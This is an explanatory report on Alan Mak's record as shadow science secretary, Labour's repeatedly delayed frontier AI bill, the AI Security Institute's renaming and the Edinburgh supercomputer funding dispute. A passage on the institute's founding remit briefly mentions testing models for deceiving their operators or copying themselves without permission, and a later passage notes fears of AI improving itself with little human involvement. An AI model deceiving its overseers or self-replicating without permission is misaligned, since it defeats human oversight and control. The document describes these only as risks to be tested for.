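# Alan Mak and the Conservative challenge to Labour's delayed frontier AI bill

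## Labour's promise of a frontier AI law and Alan Mak's role in opposition

Alan Mak has been the Conservative MP for Havant, on the south coast of England, since 2015. From November 2024 to July 2025 he was shadow secretary of state for science, innovation and technology. In that role he spoke for his party on the subject and questioned the cabinet minister responsible for it, Labour's Peter Kyle, who ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT was responsible for AI policy until July 2026, when the government merged it with the business department, as Times Higher Education reported in *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

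Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Politicians and journalists called the promised law the AI bill or the AI safety bill. "Frontier AI bill" is more exact, since the law was not meant to cover most AI. From 2025 onwards, ministers repeatedly delayed the bill.

Mak regularly attacked the government for delay, including the late publication of its AI growth plan, its late consultation on copyright and the hold-up of its computing strategy. In *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*, an article for City AM, he wrote of "bureaucratic delay and indecision". Yet there is no sign that he ever asked a minister when the frontier AI bill would come. The question does not appear among the 41 written questions in Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mak*,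 or in the speeches and oral questions on DSIT's business in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). Both websites republish the official record. He did complain about the bill's delay outside Parliament, in a press statement of 9 July 2025. Alan Mak (2025) listed twelve Labour failures on science and technology, and the tenth was "AI Bill delayed by at least another year". He gave it one line and did not say whether he wanted the bill.

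### What the Conservatives left behind

The Conservative government that lost office in July 2024 had chosen not to write a law for AI. Its 2023 white paper, a formal statement of policy, left AI regulation to existing regulators using their existing powers. Financial regulators would oversee a bank's use of AI, and health regulators would oversee a hospital's. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the regulators were to work from a common set of principles. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes this approach as governing AI at the point of use while avoiding direct regulation of the technology.

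A general-purpose model fits that scheme badly because the company that trains it may not know who will use it or for what, and no sectoral regulator's remit covers the training itself. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased worries that the light-touch approach would not be enough.

Rishi Sunak's government responded by trying to find out what the models could do. It set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and announced the AI Safety Institute that month (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). Countries at the summit agreed to support a shared scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing.

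The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the reasoning behind the institute. Companies did most of the testing of their own most advanced systems, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The institute would therefore run its own tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or acquire weapons, and how easily a determined user could break its safeguards. It would also look for effects on society, such as manipulation and bias, and test whether a model had abilities that might lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. The institute would also do research and share information between companies, governments and the public.

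The institute had no legal power over the companies, however. Its founding paper stated that it was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Before the 2024 election, Pinsent Masons wrote that leading developers had made voluntary commitments that provided for the institute to test frontier AI before its public release. A developer could go back on these commitments without breaking the law.

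The Conservatives may not have intended to stop there. In July 2024 another law firm, Taylor Wessing, wrote in *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* of persistent rumours that the outgoing government had been working on AI legislation. Observers widely expected the legislation to make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory. This is second-hand evidence, and the government introduced no such bill before it fell. But if the rumours were right, Sunak's ministers were moving towards roughly the law Labour went on to promise, and the two parties were closer on frontier AI than their later exchanges suggest.

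Mak treated the voluntary regime as a Conservative achievement. In the Commons in February 2025, he said his party had "led the way on developing safe AI" through the summit and the institute.

### What Labour promised

Kyle had worked on the idea in opposition, when he held the shadow post that Mak later took. When Labour won in 2024, he became the minister responsible for keeping the promise he had drawn up. Shadow ministers often inherit the real job, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that most of Keir Starmer's shadow cabinet kept their subjects after the election.

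In February 2024 Kyle said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code for AI companies. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, companies would have to share their test data with the government, tell it if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests under independent oversight. The plan built on the Conservative arrangement. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* reported that Labour wanted to make sure companies kept to the existing voluntary codes, without disrupting them. Kyle discussed the voluntary code again at London Tech Week in June 2024, and Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* later used his remarks to interpret the government's plans.

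Labour covered all this in half a sentence of its manifesto that summer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", Computer Weekly reported. The other half promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The manifesto specified which companies the rules would apply to and that they would be binding, but left everything else open.

Labour had promised to introduce regulation, but its commitment was more tentative in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out the new government's legislative programme less than two weeks after the election. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The programme included more than 35 bills, but ministers did not propose a specific law on AI, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government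 aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). Bird & Bird found nothing on the law's content in the speech or the accompanying briefing notes.

Nine days later, DSIT gave more detail in a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), published by the UK Parliament. The department restated the manifesto commitment and added that the legislation would put the AI Safety Institute "on a statutory footing", with a permanent remit. The "highly targeted" proposals would apply only to the small number of developers of the most powerful models, with a focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and would create no new rules for people and businesses that use AI. The government argued that the law would also benefit business by ending developers' uncertainty about future rules. It said it would consult on the proposals "shortly".

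As its title suggests, that statement mostly announced that Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, would write a plan for using AI to raise growth and improve public services. Clifford had a September deadline, but the statement gave no date for the consultation on frontier AI beyond "shortly".

In November 2024, the month Mak took up his post, Kyle pledged to legislate within a year, the first timetable given for the bill. By then it was reasonably settled that the bill would make the voluntary testing commitments legally binding and make the institute permanent, so that a later minister could not end it by reorganising a department.

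Besides the bill's date, an opposition spokesman could ask about several unsettled points that would determine how strong the law was. The government had not said how it would define "the most powerful" models, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or who would enforce them. The July statement mentioned a permanent remit for the institute but not the separate power to demand access to a model.

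### Mak's career and his opening position

Mak worked as a solicitor before he entered Parliament. According to *Alan Mak*, his official government biography, he was a government whip from April 2021, then a junior Treasury minister for two months in the summer of 2022. In March 2024 he became minister for industry and economic security, and his duties included steel, car-making, sanctions and critical minerals. DSIT was responsible for AI policy, so he had no formal part in the summit or the institute, though he served in the last few months of the government that created them.

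Mak's interest in technology predated these posts. In 2016 he founded an all-party parliamentary group (an informal cross-party body of MPs and peers) on the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for the spread of AI, robotics and similar technologies. Kyle had been a member of the group, which Mak chaired. When the two first faced each other in the Commons on 20 November 2024, Kyle recalled their work in the group and said he looked forward to a constructive relationship.

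Kemi Badenoch, the new Conservative leader, had appointed Mak on 5 November. He replaced Andrew Griffith, as Times Higher Education's *Badenoch appoints Alan Mak as shadow science secretary* (2024) reported, and moved from a shadow Treasury post. Three weeks later, he set out his approach on ConservativeHome, a website for party members and supporters. Mak wrote that the last government had made regulation "a last resort, not a first choice", whereas Labour's approach to AI could devastate the sector "by regulating it to oblivion". He also accused Labour ministers of proposing an EU-style model of AI regulation.

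That accusation is hard to reconcile with what DSIT had published in July. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI across the economy, while DSIT's statement ruled out new rules for users and limited the law to a few developers. Taylor Wessing had already told its readers not to expect anything as comprehensive as the EU's Act. Mak's article did not mention the frontier AI bill or the institute, so it is unclear whether he objected to this law or to a broader one he thought would follow.

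The article may also help explain why he did not press for a date, since a spokesman who regards regulation as a last resort has little reason to hurry a government towards more of it. But it makes his July 2025 press statement look odd, because there he counted the lack of an AI bill among Labour's failures.

He held the post for eight and a half months. TheyWorkForYou's *Alan Mak* dates his departure to 22 July 2025, when Badenoch reshuffled her team. Julia Lopez replaced him, according to the BBC's *Cleverly returns to Tory front bench as Badenoch reshuffles team*. Mak said he had turned down another role to "focus on constituency matters"; he had held Havant by only 92 votes in 2024. He has since raised AI from the back benches, asking Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, about AI and copyright in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

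### How MPs question ministers

An MP who wants an answer from a department has three main routes, and Mak used all of them.

DSIT ministers answered oral questions in the Commons chamber about every six weeks during his time in post. MPs submit their questions some days ahead; those for 25 June in the UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2025) are dated 19 June. After the minister answers, the MP may ask a follow-up without notice. Each session also has time for topical questions, which can cover any of the department's work. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025), the official record for 12 February, includes topical questions on bank fraud and the Paris AI summit.

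The Speaker calls the shadow secretary of state, usually for two questions, even if he has not won a place on the list. Parallel Parliament records ten questions from Mak across five sessions. Six were about tax, chiefly the rise in employers' national insurance. Two were about a cancelled supercomputer and technology funding, and two were about children's safety online. With so few questions, Mak had to be selective, and he unsurprisingly chose subjects with more public appeal than a law for a handful of AI developers.

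Mak did not use his written questions to ask for the date of the frontier AI bill, though this would have taken only a sentence. Lack of opportunity does not explain the omission, because MPs can submit many written questions on any part of a department's work, and the department must reply in writing. Mak sent 40 of his 41 to DSIT. About half dealt with Clifford's plan, its funding and its progress, and most of the others with life sciences, gene editing or a contract with the company Faculty AI. In one, he asked whether ministers used disappearing WhatsApp messages.

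An urgent question is the strongest of these tools and the hardest to get. MPs apply in the morning, the Speaker may select up to two for the day, and a minister must then respond in the chamber. Shadow ministers generally cannot start Commons business in most other ways, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Mak*. The page lists one urgent question by Mak, which he asked on 3 February 2025 about AstraZeneca's decision to abandon a £450 million investment in its vaccine plant on Merseyside.

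## The delayed bill and the AI Security Institute: who asked and what ministers answered

In January 2025 the government still described the frontier AI bill much as it had in its manifesto. When an MP asked whether DSIT would legislate on AI safety, the department promised on 15 January to place "new, binding requirements" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the reply, which said the proposals would build on voluntary commitments made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and put the institute on "a permanent footing". DSIT gave no date, though Kyle had pledged about two months earlier to legislate within a year.

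### The first delay

Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that by late February ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration.

Anonymous sources disagreed about how far the bill had progressed. A senior Labour figure told The Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation. Another source suggested that ministers had a bill ready before Christmas but held it back because they worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

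Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the delay with the government. After Kyle's pledge she had understood that the bill was "coming soon", but by March she doubted it. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* (Jackson, 2025) reported that her committee asked Patrick Vallance, the science minister, about the missing bill and whether the government was responding to attacks on European regulation by Elon Musk and the US vice president, JD Vance. A DSIT spokesperson told The Guardian that the department was refining its proposals, which would "incentivise innovation and investment", and would consult the public "in due course". The statement did not address whether Washington had influenced the delay.

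An MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, possibly including oversight of frontier models and enforcement. On 31 March, Feryal Clark, a junior DSIT minister, used the same phrase in her reply, saying that the government would consult "in due course" and was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute. She did not say whether it would get any powers. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the law as allowing Britain to realise safely the benefits of the most powerful systems. Unlike the January reply, it did not mention binding requirements on companies. That may have been a drafter's choice of words, but it gave MPs less to hold the government to.

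### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Meanwhile, Kyle renamed the institute, announcing the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Keir Starmer had stayed away from the summit, and Britain, like the United States, had declined to sign its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Jackson presented the refusal, the new name and the missing bill as signs that Labour was trying to keep American support.

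The government gave a different reason for refusing to sign. Baroness Twycross (2025), a culture minister, wrote to a peer in July that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. She said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Kyle's emphasis on security in Munich fits that explanation, but ministers could also have had the American motive.

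In a letter to Onwurah on 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said DSIT was handling through other programmes. He had told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were released openly, and had set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He also argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

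In a written statement the same day, which UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces, Kyle went further and said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". But in the institute's 2023 founding paper, the government had listed bias among the effects on society that the institute would examine. Kyle therefore narrowed the formal remit, even if staff had never done much work on bias. He kept the more speculative dangers in the remit. Both the letter and the statement cite Bengio's international report, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse.

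Some observers saw the new name as a retreat from caution, Jackson reported. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the risks of using frontier AI in defence. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to these systems being judged safe before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted safety evaluation kept apart from partnerships with industry, whereas Kyle's statement described the institute's work as rooted in them. Without a law, the institute depended on companies to share their models, so it could hardly avoid such partnerships.

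The renaming did not change the institute's legal status. Kyle mentioned neither the bill nor a permanent footing in his letter or his statement. No statute defined the institute's purpose, so he could change its name and remit by ministerial decision, and a successor could do the same. When an MP asked in July how its remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, Clark described the institute as a research body that studied the risks of advanced AI and developed ways to reduce them. Her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), listed no powers over companies.

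### Who asked in the summer of 2025

The most direct question about timing at DSIT's oral questions on 25 June 2025 came from Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative backbencher, who asked for the date of the government's planned AI legislation. Chris Bryant, a junior DSIT minister, answered, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them". Taken literally, this supports the source who had said in February that there were no hard proposals, although Bryant may only have been avoiding a date.

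Whittingdale's follow-up was about how legislation might affect the creative industries, not about the delay. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he asked for an assurance that any AI law would leave copyright licensing to the market. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, returned to safety and called for an international AI safety agency with headquarters in Britain, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bryant said the government was considering it.

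Later in the session Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP for Richmond Park, reminded ministers that Kyle had promised in July 2024 to consult on frontier AI "shortly", and said recent reports suggested the consultation would not come until summer 2026. She asked why there was a delay when AI companies admitted that their systems could help people develop biological and nuclear weapons. Bryant said he had not heard the question because MPs were cheering the shadow chancellor's arrival, and offered to write to Olney. The transcript in Westminster Brief also includes a question from an unnamed Conservative shadow minister about government contracts going to large foreign technology companies.

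On 7 July, another MP asked for the timetable of the consultation on the AI bill. Clark replied that the government planned to publish the consultation "later this year", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This was more definite than "in due course" and earlier than the summer 2026 date in Olney's question. Even so, a consultation late in 2025 would have left little time to meet Kyle's November deadline for legislation.

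On 18 July Clark answered an MP who had asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. She wrote that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators, and that departments were helping those regulators improve their AI skills. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows that she mentioned neither the institute nor the bill. Her word "most" left room for separate rules on frontier models, which Labour had originally planned to combine with reliance on existing regulators for everything else. She did not address that exception, which was the subject of the MP's question.

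Six days later Twycross told the peer that the government still had an "ambition" to introduce AI legislation, so Clark's silence did not mean that ministers had dropped it. Twycross added that the legislation would have to fit a wider global approach to AI security and keep the burden on business low.

### Mak's record over the same months

Mak was in post during all these exchanges, but he did not mention the frontier AI bill or the institute in any of his 41 written questions. Others asked the questions of 7 and 18 July, which came closest to what an opposition spokesman might have asked. Beyond the Vote lists nine questions from Mak dated 8 and 9 July, all about Clifford's plan.

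In one of the nine, Mak asked what discussions Kyle had held with cabinet colleagues about how regulators were enabling AI innovation. DSIT replied with the same paragraph, word for word, that Clark used on 18 July to answer an MP's question about new statutory powers for the institute, and added a sentence about regular talks with colleagues. The paragraph reads like a stock reply on AI regulation, so it is weak evidence that the government had made a decision about the institute.

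Mak praised the institute in the Commons on 12 February 2025, during a debate on Labour's Data (Use and Access) Bill. In a summary of the speech on his website, he also accused Labour of having "skipped the international AI Summit". Starmer did skip the summit, but the government had not stayed away altogether, since Britain signed agreements in Paris.

DSIT ministers took oral questions the same day. UK Parliament lists questions that MPs had submitted on subjects such as Google's quantum computing chip and digital services for small businesses. Mak did not ask about the bill or the institute at that session or any other.

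Two days later Kyle renamed the institute whose creation Mak had just praised. There is no known public comment from Mak on the change. Parallel Parliament lists a written question from him dated 14 February, the day of the announcement, but it is about bonuses for DSIT officials. He could have used the renaming to defend the institute's original remit or to ask what had become of the permanent footing.

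Mak's only known complaint about the bill's delay is a line in his press statement of 9 July, two days after Clark had promised a consultation that year. He put the delay at "at least another year", which is closer to the reports Olney had cited in the Commons than to Clark's answer. He could have asked the department which was right. A week later, he gave Labour an F for performance, quality of work and vision in *Labour's record on science and technology is simply a year of failure* (Mak, 2025), an article laid out as a school report. He based the grades on matters such as the national insurance rise, research funding and the late computing strategy.

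Onwurah, Whittingdale and Olney did not achieve much more. Onwurah got a press statement from the department, Whittingdale got a joke about Eeyore, and Olney got the offer of a letter. But they put the question on record, and Onwurah and Olney asked for a reason as well as a date. As shadow secretary of state, Mak was better placed than any of them to keep asking.

### No bill by December 2026

From November 2025 ministers declined to speculate about future bills. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the programme for the next parliamentary session, contained no AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) called AI legislation "conspicuously absent". Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a law firm note, found AI only at the margins of other proposals. The main one was a Regulating for Growth Bill with powers to create "sandboxes",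 in which businesses can test new products in real settings under controlled conditions. Sandboxes make products easier to test and sell, but they would not oblige a frontier developer to show its models to anyone.

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), but it did not say what the right approach would be. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which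 risks they should address.

That month ministers also appeared to be seeking some of the missing powers through another bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed a new clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, the government will have a legal way to access the models without a frontier AI bill. Downing Street's 30 November summary of the cyber bill did not mention the clause and described only tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers.

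The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee has a Labour chair, Liam Byrne, and two Conservatives among its eleven members. It praised the AI Security Institute's work but noted that the institute "is not a regulator", as the Conservative government had also said when it founded the institute. The committee said voluntary cooperation could not guarantee disclosure of incidents or access to a model before release, or that a company would act when the institute judged a model less safe than the company did.

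The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt their deployment. It recommended a mixture of measures, including targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and international agreement, and warned that none would be enough alone. It also acknowledged that any British law would face a difficulty because American and Chinese companies build most of the advanced models outside Britain's jurisdiction.

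Burnham discussed the subject on 30 November with the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham feared a point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. His response was a cabinet committee on AI and a proposed international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. At home he offered companies the institute's help with evaluating their models and asked them to be transparent, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

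Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) described this on 2 December as putting international agreement before domestic legislation. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, telling the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He said no country could pass such a law on its own, and Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. He also rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*. Legally required testing had been the core of Labour's plan in 2024.

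An anonymous source had said in February 2025 that ministers thought a law might drive AI companies away, and Reynolds was making a version of that argument in public. Constantin reported that officials fear the institute could lose early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator. That fear also shows how much the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, a weakness that Byrne's committee wanted Parliament to fix. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His argument relies on companies wanting British customers enough to accept the rules, while Reynolds thinks they might withhold their newest models instead.

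## The clash over the AI Opportunities Action Plan and computing funds

Mak's main clash with Kyle over AI came on 13 January 2025, when Kyle presented Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan to the Commons and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. According to Hansard (2025), Kyle promised to increase Britain's public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. He also announced "AI growth zones", where data centres would get power and planning approval faster. Neither man mentioned the frontier AI bill in their exchange, although DSIT repeated its promise of binding rules in a written answer two days later.

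### Nine questions and one answer

Mak spoke directly after Kyle. He thanked Clifford, whom he had known for years, and credited the last government with spotting the opportunities of AI early. He then asked nine questions, and Kyle answered one. The table also includes what Kyle told other MPs that day, or what he had told peers two months earlier, which the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) records.

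| Mak's question | Kyle's reply to Mak | What Kyle said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Will he rule out aligning with EU rules on AI? | None | Nothing |
| Will he guarantee the future of the government's AI incubator and the gov.uk chatbot? | None | In November he said the incubator was joining DSIT and 15,000 businesses would try the chatbot |
| Will the AI sector have reliable energy? | None | A new AI Energy Council would advise on supply |
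| Why did he let the Chancellor cut computing funds? | The money had never existed | He repeated this to two other MPs |
| Why did Labour keep delaying the plan? | None | Nothing |
| Will he apologise for the national insurance rise? | None | Nothing |
| When will he publish spending plans, and what will he cut to pay for the 50 commitments? | None | A computing strategy would follow in the spring; nothing on cuts |
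| Why create two new public bodies? | None | He had described their purposes in his opening statement |
| Will those bodies add red tape? | None | Nothing |

Mak had one turn and no follow-up, so Kyle could choose which of his nine questions to answer. If Mak had asked fewer, Kyle's omissions would have been more obvious. The question about spending was probably the most useful, because the government had accepted 50 recommendations without publishing their cost, but it came between a demand for an apology and a complaint about quangos.

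"Quango" usually means a public body that works at arm's length from ministers. Mak named only the Energy Council. The other was apparently the new team to support British AI companies, which Kyle announced alongside the council in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Kyle could have pointed out that neither fits the word very well, since he and the energy secretary would chair the council themselves and he had described the other body as a "dedicated team".

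Mak had called the plan "drenched in Labour gobbledegook", with its "missions", "clusters" and "sector champions". Kyle defended Clifford, replying that it was "not Labour's report but Matt Clifford's report" and that Mak could hardly praise the man and mock his work. This was a fair answer to the complaint about jargon, but it did not help Kyle much on money or dates, because the government decided when to publish Clifford's recommendations and how to pay for them. Nor was the plan Clifford's work alone, since under his terms of reference DSIT officials were to help him prepare it.

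### Had the Treasury committed the £1.3 billion?

Mak said that one of Labour's first acts in office had been to cut £1.3 billion for computing, including projects that Clifford said in his report deserved support. Kyle answered that the Conservatives had never allocated the money and called the project "a fraud committed on the scientific community".

Of the £1.3 billion that Labour dropped in August 2024, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Exascale machines can perform a billion billion operations per second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives scientists and AI researchers access to powerful computers.

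The Conservatives had promised the money. In his March 2023 Budget the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, told MPs, "I today commit around £900 million of funding" for an exascale machine and the research resource, according to Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*. But the Budget document, quoted in Silicon UK's *Budget 2023* (2023), made the investment "subject to the usual business case processes", meaning officials still had to justify the spending and get it approved.

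On the day of the Budget, an MP asked which department's budget the £900 million would come from. George Freeman, the Conservative science minister, replied a week later without naming one. He repeated the condition and said details would follow once the approval process had finished, according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023). The process had still not finished when Labour took office. Feryal Clark told an MP on 25 July 2024 that the Edinburgh programme "remains subject to" business case approvals, according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024).

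The £500 million came later, in the UK government's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023). The Treasury wrote that the government "will be investing" this sum over the next two financial years, bringing "total planned investment" in computing to more than £1.5 billion. That passage did not make the £500 million conditional on a business case, so Mak's complaint is somewhat stronger for the research resource than for the supercomputer, although planned investment is not the same as money in a department's budget.

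Labour's account was consistent. DSIT said in August 2024 that no new funding for the programmes had been allocated, and Clark repeated this about the supercomputer in September, in another answer on Parallel Parliament. Kyle gave his fullest defence to the Lords committee in November. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) quotes him as saying that no one could produce "a single piece of paper" from DSIT confirming the funding. He said his choices had been to take the money from other parts of his budget, carry on as if the programme were funded, or ask the Treasury for money that was not there.

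No known public document proves Kyle wrong. A Treasury letter or a line in DSIT's budget would have settled the matter in Mak's favour, and former Conservative ministers had good reason to produce one. Mak kept saying the project was "fully funded" without offering such evidence. His speech of 13 January was also inconsistent. He said the Conservatives had "provided £500 million for AI compute", which appears to be the same £500 million he then accused Labour of cutting.

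But Kyle overstated his case too. He later told Mak that the previous government had spent years making "verbal commitments", but the Treasury had published these commitments in a Budget and an Autumn Statement. On 13 January he told Saqib Bhatti, another Conservative, that the last government "did not commit a single penny" to the projects. That may be true of the £1.3 billion, but the Conservatives had funded some research computing. The Herald reported that a separate £300 million in funding for the AI Research Resource had already been distributed and would continue.

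"Fraud" is also a strong word for announcing a project before approving the money. But Edinburgh had spent £31 million expecting the computer to go ahead, so the university had good reason to be angry with the Conservatives for promising too early and with Labour for withdrawing.

The argument over allocation also obscured a choice that Labour did make. Even if the budget contained nothing to cut, Kyle could have argued for new money, his third option. He told Bhatti that paying for the projects might mean cutting "thousands of research grants". This was a serious argument about priorities, and a better one than saying there had been no decision to make.

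### The May exchange and the June reversal

Mak raised the supercomputer again at DSIT questions on 14 May 2025, asking whether the government would reinstate it. He told MPs that Edinburgh thought the cancellation would be a disaster unless ministers reversed it. Kyle repeated that the Treasury had never committed the money and that "not a single letter" about it had reached his department. He had started to promise a new computing strategy when the Speaker cut him off for taking too long.

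In his second question, Mak said the project "was fully funded, and the Secretary of State knows it". As Parallel Parliament records, he also said that the United States, Germany and Japan were investing more while Britain cancelled projects, and that the Chancellor was about to cut DSIT's budget in real terms. He asked whether Kyle would let the Treasury cancel more. Kyle replied that the strategy would be "fully funded and fully delivered".

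In January Kyle had promised the strategy for the spring, but in May he did not say when he would publish it, according to Villegas (2025) in *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary*. She also reported that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, faced a £300 million cut that year, which gave Mak's worry about the budget some support.

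He also had a point about other countries. Slides dated 29 May and published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2025) list three exascale machines in the United States and one due in Germany that summer. Japan had run a machine about half that size since 2020. The slides report "no news" on Britain's exascale project and an extension of its existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, until November 2026.

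Two weeks later, in the June spending review, the government confirmed up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the University of Edinburgh's *University set to host £750m national supercomputer*. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025) noted that ministers had dropped the £800 million version ten months earlier. The Scottish secretary, Ian Murray, called the investment a "landmark", and Holyrood treated it as a U-turn.

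The answer to Mak's question in May turned out to be yes, at a slightly lower price. Mak could reasonably claim that Labour had restored what it should not have dropped, while Kyle could claim that the project now had money behind it for the first time. Mak's pressure was probably not decisive. In January, Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP from Edinburgh, had asked Kyle to bring the project forward within six months, and Chris Law of the Scottish National Party had asked whether Edinburgh would get the new machine. The university also had its own reasons to lobby.

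Labour eventually put more into the AI Research Resource than it had withdrawn. In June 2026 Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, told MPs that the resource had more than £1 billion of funding for the current spending period. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) he said that the government still had to buy the new system, and wanted one that could run different kinds of chips so that British companies could supply some of them. The government has promised the money for Edinburgh's machine, but it is uncertain how far the university has got with it. The extension announced for ARCHER2 ran only until November 2026.

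### What Mak's written questions brought out

Mak followed up the January exchange with written questions on 4 and 5 February 2025. They were narrower than his questions in the chamber and harder to dismiss as party politics, but he got little more from the answers.

He asked when Clifford had submitted the plan, whether DSIT had requested changes, whether it had edited the text before publication, and whether Kyle had made an impact assessment. Clark gave all four questions the same reply, writing that the plan was "an independent report", that Clifford had regularly updated ministers before submitting it, and that the government would assess the impact of each recommendation when about to introduce it. The published answer on requested changes is dated 12 February.

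This answered the question about an impact assessment, since it meant there had not been one for the plan as a whole. Clark did not give the date of submission or say whether officials had changed anything. An independent author can still accept edits from a department, especially when its staff are helping him to write. Such edits may not have been improper, but if there were none, Clark could have said so in a sentence.

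Mak asked six questions about funding, covering the cost of the plan, whether DSIT had allocated funding, whether it had received any extra, and the budgets for the new supercomputing facility, the AI Opportunities Unit and UK Sovereign AI. The government gave the same stock answer to all six, with no figures. According to Beyond the Vote, it said that the plan was "fully funded under the current Spending Review", but also that it had "already funded parts" of the plan and that departments would work the details into future spending plans. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a fully funded plan would not depend on later spending decisions.

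This was awkward for DSIT because Kyle, its minister, had spent months attacking the Conservatives for announcing unfunded projects. The cases differed in that DSIT said it had already funded some of the work. But Mak had asked for the kind of evidence Kyle had demanded from his predecessors, and DSIT did not provide it.

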